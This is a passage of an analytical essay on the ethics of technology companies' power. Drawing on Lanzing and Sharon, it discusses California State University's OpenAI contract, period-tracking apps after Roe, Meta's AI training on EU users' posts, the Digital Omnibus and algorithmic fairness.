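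Dependence could still grow, because OpenAI's plans included chatbots for particular courses, and a lecturer who builds a course around one may have to rebuild it if the university changes supplier. California State University awarded the first contract without competitive bidding. In a prepared explanation reported by Michigan Public, it said it had evaluated various AI tools and vendors and found OpenAI uniquely placed to meet its needs. In November 2026 the University of California, the state's other public university system, signed its own agreement with OpenAI for 1.2 million dollars a year, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The two contracts may include different things, but the price gap is wide enough to ask whether California State University could have paid less.

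Universities also have alternatives that governments lacked in 2020. The University of California and the state's community colleges are discussing whether to expand their own AI systems, partly to save money and avoid data security risks, according to LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026).

There is little public evidence that OpenAI imposed its agenda on California State University. The broadcaster NPR obtained an internal planning document from December 2024 that called a partnership with OpenAI "a huge branding opp[ortunity]". The university's chief information officer, Ed Clark, said that OpenAI was the most cost-effective choice and that an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had unanimously recommended the renewal.

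It is less clear that the wider university had much say. The survey had no question about whether people supported the contract. Hyson (2026) reported in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* that faculty members had petitioned against renewal in January and that students at San Diego State University were still demanding cancellation in October.

The dispute over values is harder to judge. The petitioners objected that ChatGPT Edu was not designed for education. One of them, Martha Kenney of San Francisco State University, argues that general-purpose chatbots do not suit an institution whose work is to produce reliable knowledge and cite its sources. One computer science student told NPR that she stopped using AI for coding because it had become a crutch. In the survey, about 64 per cent of students said AI had helped their learning, but roughly 65 per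 cent doubted that it was benefiting education overall. These opinions do not show how much anyone learned.

Zach Justus, a communications professor at the university's Chico campus, defends the contract by arguing that wealthier students would otherwise have better tools. Walzer's theory can count against the contract, but it also supports Justus's argument, because it holds that wealth should not buy educational advantage.

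Justus and a colleague, Nik Janos, also argue that ChatGPT Edu protects sensitive data better than the free version, which is a good reason to prefer it. As with contact tracing, though, better data protection does not determine who should decide how chatbots are used in teaching, or how easily the university could stop using ChatGPT Edu.

### The debate in the Netherlands

In December 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the rectors of the Dutch universities warned in the newspaper de Volkskrant that reliance on commercial digital platforms threatened their institutions' independence. In June 2025 a group of academics, including Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij of Radboud University, published an open letter against the uncritical adoption of AI in universities and asked their employers to reconsider financial ties with AI companies. Lanzing is a member of a joint AI task force of the University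 of Amsterdam and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, but the rectors' article and the open letter don't necessarily reflect her views.

The concern extends to schools. Stevens and colleagues describe a study by Kerssens and Van Dijck of Bingel, a learning app used in Dutch education that adapts to each pupil. Kerssens and Van Dijck argue that such software draws local and national education systems into a global digital market. A school or university can contribute to that shift by making a series of purchases that each seem reasonable.

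### Objections to the concept

The word "transgression" suggests wrongdoing before anyone has examined the effects, and defenders of the term use it in two ways. Stevens and colleagues call the power that companies gain in new spheres illegitimate, as does Sphere Transgression Watch. But iHub, the Radboud research centre behind the tool, says on its *Sphere Transgression Watch* page that transgressions may be beneficial, and Sharon asks which ones harm and which help. She also doubts that complete separation is desirable or feasible, and proposes using law, professional practice and oversight to set conditions for companies entering a sphere.

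The milder use is easier to defend. Radboud's university hospital worked on Parkinson's disease with Verily, a sister company of Google, because the hospital's researchers expected Verily's data analysis to help them answer important clinical questions. Calling this collaboration a transgression gives us good reason to ask who controls the data and chooses the research questions, but it does not show that the hospital should have refused.

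Spheres are also hard to delimit. Hospitals, schools and government all use digital technology, so it may not be a separate sphere in the way that health is. Stevens and colleagues raise this problem and reply that the idea is useful as a heuristic, because it shows how digital expertise turns into power in other spheres. A heuristic is enough for deciding what to ask about a contract, but not for calling a company's power illegitimate, because that judgement depends on there being a real boundary to cross.

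Universities are also a difficult case for Walzer's theory, because he derives the principles of each sphere from meanings that people share, and people at California State University disagree about what the university is for. Clark defends the contract as preparation for work, while Kenney stresses reliable knowledge. Public universities prepared students for jobs long before OpenAI existed, so the company did not introduce that value. Walzer's theory helps explain why the two sides disagree, but it provides no way to decide which is right.

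Critics could add that universities have always bought textbooks and laboratory equipment from companies without anyone calling it tyranny, Walzer's word for domination across spheres. Sharon's distinction between contributing to a policy and determining it answers this objection well. Apple and Google determined how governments could trace infections, whereas OpenAI, as far as public evidence shows, supplies a tool that the university can stop using. Contact tracing is therefore the clearer transgression, although the university's position would worsen if its courses came to rely on one company's product.

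### What the Digital Markets Act can do

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which began to apply in 2023, addresses part of the problem governments faced in 2020. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers. The first gatekeepers the Commission designated were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper must give other providers free access to the operating system features that its own services use. A health authority might now rely on this rule to demand background Bluetooth for an app it designed itself, though Apple could still take necessary and proportionate measures to keep its phones secure.

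The Act would do less for a European university that signed a contract like the Californian one. It applies to listed types of service, including search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants. The list adopted in 2022 does not name chatbots, so the Act covers a chatbot only if it fits a listed type and the Commission has designated its provider as a gatekeeper for that service. Even then, the Act is meant to keep digital markets open and fair, and it does not require a university to consult its lecturers or keep enough expertise to manage without the supplier.

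Sharon and Gellert found similar gaps in the EU's wider efforts to contain large technology companies. As Stevens and colleagues summarise their argument, the EU's proposals do not ensure a fair return for the public sector or stop companies from reshaping whole sectors or becoming indispensable to basic services. A university can reduce some of these risks itself by inviting competing bids and making sure lecturers can move their course materials to another system. It has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when its courses do not yet depend on the product.

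## Period-tracking apps, personal data and the training of AI models

Lanzing's reply to Sharon, that privacy still deserves priority in some cases, comes from a chapter about apps that track periods and fertility. *Our Bodies, Our Data, Our Choices* (2025) examines how the debate about these apps changed after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* on 24 June 2022 and ended the constitutional right to abortion.

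### Period apps after Roe

Apps such as Clue, Flo and Glow predict a user's periods and fertile days. Some also let her record sexual activity, contraception, moods and attempts to conceive. Before 2022, critics mostly worried about what companies did with this information. Some apps shared it with third parties such as Meta, and advertisers targeted expectant mothers with baby products. The games company Activision Blizzard offered employees a dollar a day to use a set of family planning apps.

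After the ruling, the same records became possible evidence in states that ban abortion. Several missed periods may indicate a pregnancy, and a period after that may indicate an abortion. The same pattern may also indicate a miscarriage or a hormonal condition, so the records could throw suspicion on someone who had done nothing illegal. The police would not have to collect this data, because companies already hold it for commercial reasons and the authorities could force them to hand it over. HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, does not cover what people enter in a period app.

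Lanzing reviewed the remedies that experts and app companies proposed in the press and on social media. Some experts called for a stronger HIPAA or for companies to follow it voluntarily. The sociologist Gina Neff urged women to delete their period trackers at once. Flo promised an anonymous mode. Stardust, another period app, advertised encryption that would prevent it from giving the government any tracking data, and rose to the top of Apple's American app store.

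Lanzing considers such measures important but too narrow. A woman who deletes her app may still search for a clinic, pay for the appointment online and carry her phone there, and each of these leaves a record. Deletion also keeps her information from everyone, whereas informational privacy should let her choose who sees it. Medical research has long neglected women's bodies, including how the signs of heart disease differ in women, so women have good reasons to share such data with clinics and researchers.

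The remedies also leave protection to individual users and the goodwill of companies. Lanzing wants constitutions or federal laws to protect privacy as a human right that covers decisions and bodies as well as information. She finds it remarkable that the debate hardly mentioned decisional privacy, even though *Roe* had rested on it. She also argues that the risks are unequal. About a third of the people who have abortions in the United States are Black, most of them on low incomes, and prosecutions might fall disproportionately on them.

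### The disagreement with Sharon

Sharon argues that focusing too much on privacy distracts from the power companies gain when public services depend on them. Lanzing accepts much of this. The databases that prosecutors might now demand exist because companies expanded into reproductive health, where users lack the protection patients have in a clinic. If those companies promise to shield women from the police, women come to depend on businesses whose interests may change. Lanzing asks whether companies should be "the bulwark against unwanted government interference".

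She nevertheless rejects the conclusion that the debate should move beyond privacy. In her view, people who conclude this equate privacy with data protection, which a company can provide through encryption. Decisional privacy requires more, because encryption does not give a woman the right to make the decision. Privacy also has a social dimension, since a state's relationship with its citizens is shaped by what it may know about them and which of their decisions it may interfere in. Lanzing concludes that privacy in this fuller sense rightly dominates the debate about period apps after *Roe*. She limits the claim to that case and agrees that privacy should not dominate all criticism of technology.

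Her reply succeeds for that case. The main harm is that a state may punish a woman for a decision about her own body, and dependence on companies explains only how the state found out. Lanzing mentions that Poland centralised the storage of pregnancy data after it began enforcing anti-abortion laws. A register like that would threaten women even if no technology company were involved.

The reply does not refute Sharon's broader argument. During the pandemic, Apple and Google mostly left people free to decide whether to use a contact-tracing app, but restricted what governments could build. Decisional privacy protects a person's decisions and hardly addresses a government's loss of control. Lanzing also shows that data protection, a version of privacy she considers inadequate, dominated the public debate about period apps, so Sharon's complaint about how people actually discuss privacy still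 holds.

Decisional privacy is harder to invoke against the state. It protects people from those who have no legitimate say in their decisions, but supporters of abortion bans believe the state has a legitimate say in abortion because it must protect the fetus. Calling the decision private assumes the point they dispute. Lanzing appeals to women's autonomy and to the long history of controlling their bodies, but those arguments have to succeed before an appeal to privacy can settle the dispute.

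### Bread, organs and data

In her thesis, Lanzing had raised the more basic question of whether anyone should trade personal data at all. In her 2019 interview with Cursor, she compared bread, which is obviously merchandise, with organs, which most people think nobody should trade. She objected that the trade in data gives large technology companies great power over people's lives, and that companies are harder to hold to account than governments. One of her examples was the period app Maya, which had sold information about its users to Facebook.

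The comparison with organ sales shows that a society can ban the sale of something, but it doesn't show that data should be treated the same way. Someone who sells her data still has it, unlike someone who sells a kidney. Selling data is worse in one respect, because the buyer can copy it indefinitely and the seller cannot get the copies back. In both trades, people short of money feel the most pressure to sell. An insurance discount for wearing a tracker, for example, is worth most to those who struggle with the premium.

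Lanzing's argument about power is a better case for limiting what large companies may collect and do than for banning every sale of personal data. A university that pays fifty volunteers for their sleep records gains hardly any power over them. Her contrast between companies and governments has also become less comforting since 2022, because the period-app chapter describes governments that could use the data companies have collected.

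Some Facebook users want payment for the use of their personal data rather than a ban. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim*, Meta lost an appeal to stop millions of them from claiming damages for that use. Such payments would put a price on data, and Lanzing's objection would still apply even if the price were fair.

A ban on selling data would also not cover companies' use of data they already hold. Meta, for example, can train an AI model on its users' posts without buying or selling them.

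### Meta and the posts of European users

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on the public posts of adults in the EU and on their conversations with its AI, as Burger reported for Reuters. The posts include past and future text, photos and comments. Private posts are excluded. People can object by filling in a form for each of their accounts, and according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), even people without an account can opt out. Lanzing's chapter is about period apps, not model training, so applying it to Meta is an inference.

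The GDPR allows a company to use personal data without consent if it needs the data to pursue a "legitimate interest" and people's own interests and rights do not outweigh that interest. In this case the interest is commercial. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes it as developing and marketing a new AI product. People have a right to object to such use.

Meta first presented the plan in March 2024 to the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU. Meta paused the plan three months later after the regulator raised concerns. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, for general criteria, and the Board issued them in December 2024. The regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed before training was due to start on 27 May 2025, including clearer notices,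 an easier objection form and measures to remove identifying details. The regulator did not stop the training, but required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to stop Meta's AI training. The court accepted Meta's legitimate interest and, according to Digital Watch's *German court allows Meta to use Facebook and Instagram data*, found that no less intrusive method would have been equally effective. It also gave weight to Meta's plan to use only publicly accessible data. The law firm Freshfields (2025), which finds the decision convincing, notes that the court applied the standards for injunction proceedings. The ruling therefore does not settle the question for the whole EU. By September, LinkedIn was also relying on legitimate interest and an opt-out, according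 to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025).

The judges' point about public data is weaker than it looks if privacy depends on relationships. Suppose a woman wrote publicly about her miscarriage in 2012. She accepted that strangers might read the post, but could hardly have expected a company to use it to build a chatbot. Meta can answer that anyone who publishes something gives up most control over who reads it and why. That answer is reasonable for a remark about football, but much less so for a post about a miscarriage. The GDPR treats health data as sensitive and allows companies to use it only under narrow exceptions.

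### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, has not yet changed the GDPR's rules on AI training. Its amendments to the AI Act are in force, but those on data protection are still under negotiation. The Commission wants a new article confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI. The EU's data protection bodies supported the idea in February 2026 on condition that the law added safeguards, but the member states rejected the idea in April, according to Agence Europe (2026).

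The member states then changed their minds, and on 21 October 2026 their governments agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of the article. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they also decided to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then agree on a text.

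Critics and supporters disagree about how much the article would change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb warns that it would let companies lawfully use almost any personal data for AI, including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes a milder change, in which training would still rest on the GDPR's existing legitimate-interest provision and people would keep their right to object. The think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), welcomes the Commission's original article because it would remove legal uncertainty.

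The practical difference for Meta may be small, since it already trains AI models on this basis and a court has declined to stop it. The article would matter more to companies with a weaker case, because consumer groups would find it harder to argue that people's rights outweigh a company's interest.

### What an opt-out protects

A user who objects in time keeps her public posts out of later training and can go on posting publicly. Writing in October, Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, described users who gave their reasons for objecting and received Meta's approval by e-mail. By Lanzing's standards, the objection form is better than the regulator's other suggestion, which is to make all public posts private. A woman who writes about her miscarriage so that others can find her would then no longer reach them, a loss Lanzing also sees in deletion.

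An objection does little about models that Meta has already trained because, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out, there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution afterwards. It is also poorly suited to information that other people share. If the woman's sister publicly congratulates her on a pregnancy, the sister's choices presumably determine whether Meta uses the post.

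The form does not protect decisional privacy either. If a woman keeps her posts out of the training data, a chatbot trained on millions of other people's posts can still steer her decisions using what she tells it in conversation. Even if a million people objected, Meta would still have far more posts than most European companies could collect. Sharon's analysis explains that advantage better than Lanzing's does, because Meta keeps it even when it respects every objection.

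Meta also made participation the default, so anyone who misses the notification or puts off the form is included. Asking for consent first would protect more people, but would probably leave Meta with much less data.

Lanzing's argument partly supports training AI models on personal data. She wants women to be able to share their data because medicine has neglected them. CERRE similarly counts linguistic and cultural diversity among the aims that developers share with the people whose data they use. For example, a chatbot trained on few Maltese posts might serve Maltese speakers badly. But Lanzing has in mind sharing data with clinics, hospitals and research organisations, and she wants women to control what they share. Her argument therefore applies to the terms on which companies train their models, and gives no reason to oppose all training.

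The danger from law enforcement applies mostly to stored conversations. A prosecutor who wants to know whether a woman asked about abortion pills could find out directly from a log of her questions to a chatbot, but would learn little from a model trained on millions of public posts. Objecting to training does not by itself delete the log.

### The sale of Character.AI

Lanzing argued in 2018 that people cannot properly consent to uses of their data that they cannot foresee, partly because companies change their policies and buy one another. Character.AI, a service whose users confide in chatbot companions, became a test of this argument when it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won the auction for its platform, subject to court approval. The service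 will continue, and the buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18. Many US state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

The case supports a modest version of Lanzing's claim. Users could have foreseen that a start-up might fail or be sold, which privacy policies often mention, but they could not have known who would buy their conversations or what the buyer might want with them. However, a new owner does not necessarily use the data in a new way, and one that only keeps the service running may do only what users would have expected.

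The exclusion of minors shows that a rule can protect people from the effects of a sale they did not foresee. Teenagers benefited from the exclusion without having to read a privacy policy or fill in a form. Lanzing has long argued that protection should come from rules of this kind.

Meta's recent conduct also supports her point about changing terms. In October 2026 it revised its terms for business accounts so that it could train AI on content from websites connected to those accounts. According to Cole's *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (2026), Meta removed the word "train" after protests and had paused the new terms by early November.

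### "Just Not Fair" and structural injustice

Lanzing's current project, "Just Not Fair", is about systems such as facial recognition and algorithms that predict fraud or crime, which judge people, often without asking them to disclose anything. Her University of Amsterdam profile lists the project as running from 2025 to 2029, but the university's page on the grant lists 2026 to 2030.

Researchers often judge such systems by algorithmic fairness, which usually means comparing how a system treats different groups, for example by checking whether a fraud algorithm wrongly flags immigrants more often than other people. In *Just not Fair*, Lanzing (2025) calls this concept inadequate because it leaves out the institutions and other social structures in which algorithms operate, and therefore misses causes of discrimination such as unequal power. She proposes judging the systems by structural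 injustice instead, meaning disadvantage that institutions and unequal power relations produce even when nobody acts wrongly and no system is faulty.

Comparing the fraud algorithm's error rates for immigrants and everyone else would not reveal how it can burden poor people. Even if engineers made the rates equally low, a government that used it only on people who receive benefits would still constantly check poor people while leaving wealthy tax evaders unchecked. A person on benefits may also be unable to afford a lawyer or to go months without a wrongly stopped payment.

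A facial recognition system that often misidentifies Black people may lead to wrongful arrests, and correcting it would prevent some of them. But if the police use it mainly in Black neighbourhoods, greater accuracy can also make matters worse by making unequal surveillance more effective. Crime prediction has a further problem because police records partly reflect where officers have patrolled. An algorithm may predict those records equally well for every district and still send officers back to the places they already watch most.

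Lanzing set out the basic argument before the project began, in the Dutch article *Algoritmische Rechtvaardigheid* ("Algorithmic justice", 2024). She accepts that removing bias from algorithms is important, but argues that it leaves existing power structures in place. Following the political theorist Langdon Winner, she asks whether a technology is just before asking how to improve it. She also criticises the current hype around AI for distracting from serious problems that AI has long caused.

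The project does not appear to have published results from its three case studies yet. Its hardest task may be to say what an authority should do once it recognises a structural injustice. If a city abandons its fraud algorithm, caseworkers in the same institutions will choose whom to investigate, and they may be just as biased. Measures of fairness at least let the city compare the algorithm with the caseworkers. Anyone using Lanzing's framework would have to make that comparison too, and also ask why the city looks for fraud among people on benefits in the first place.
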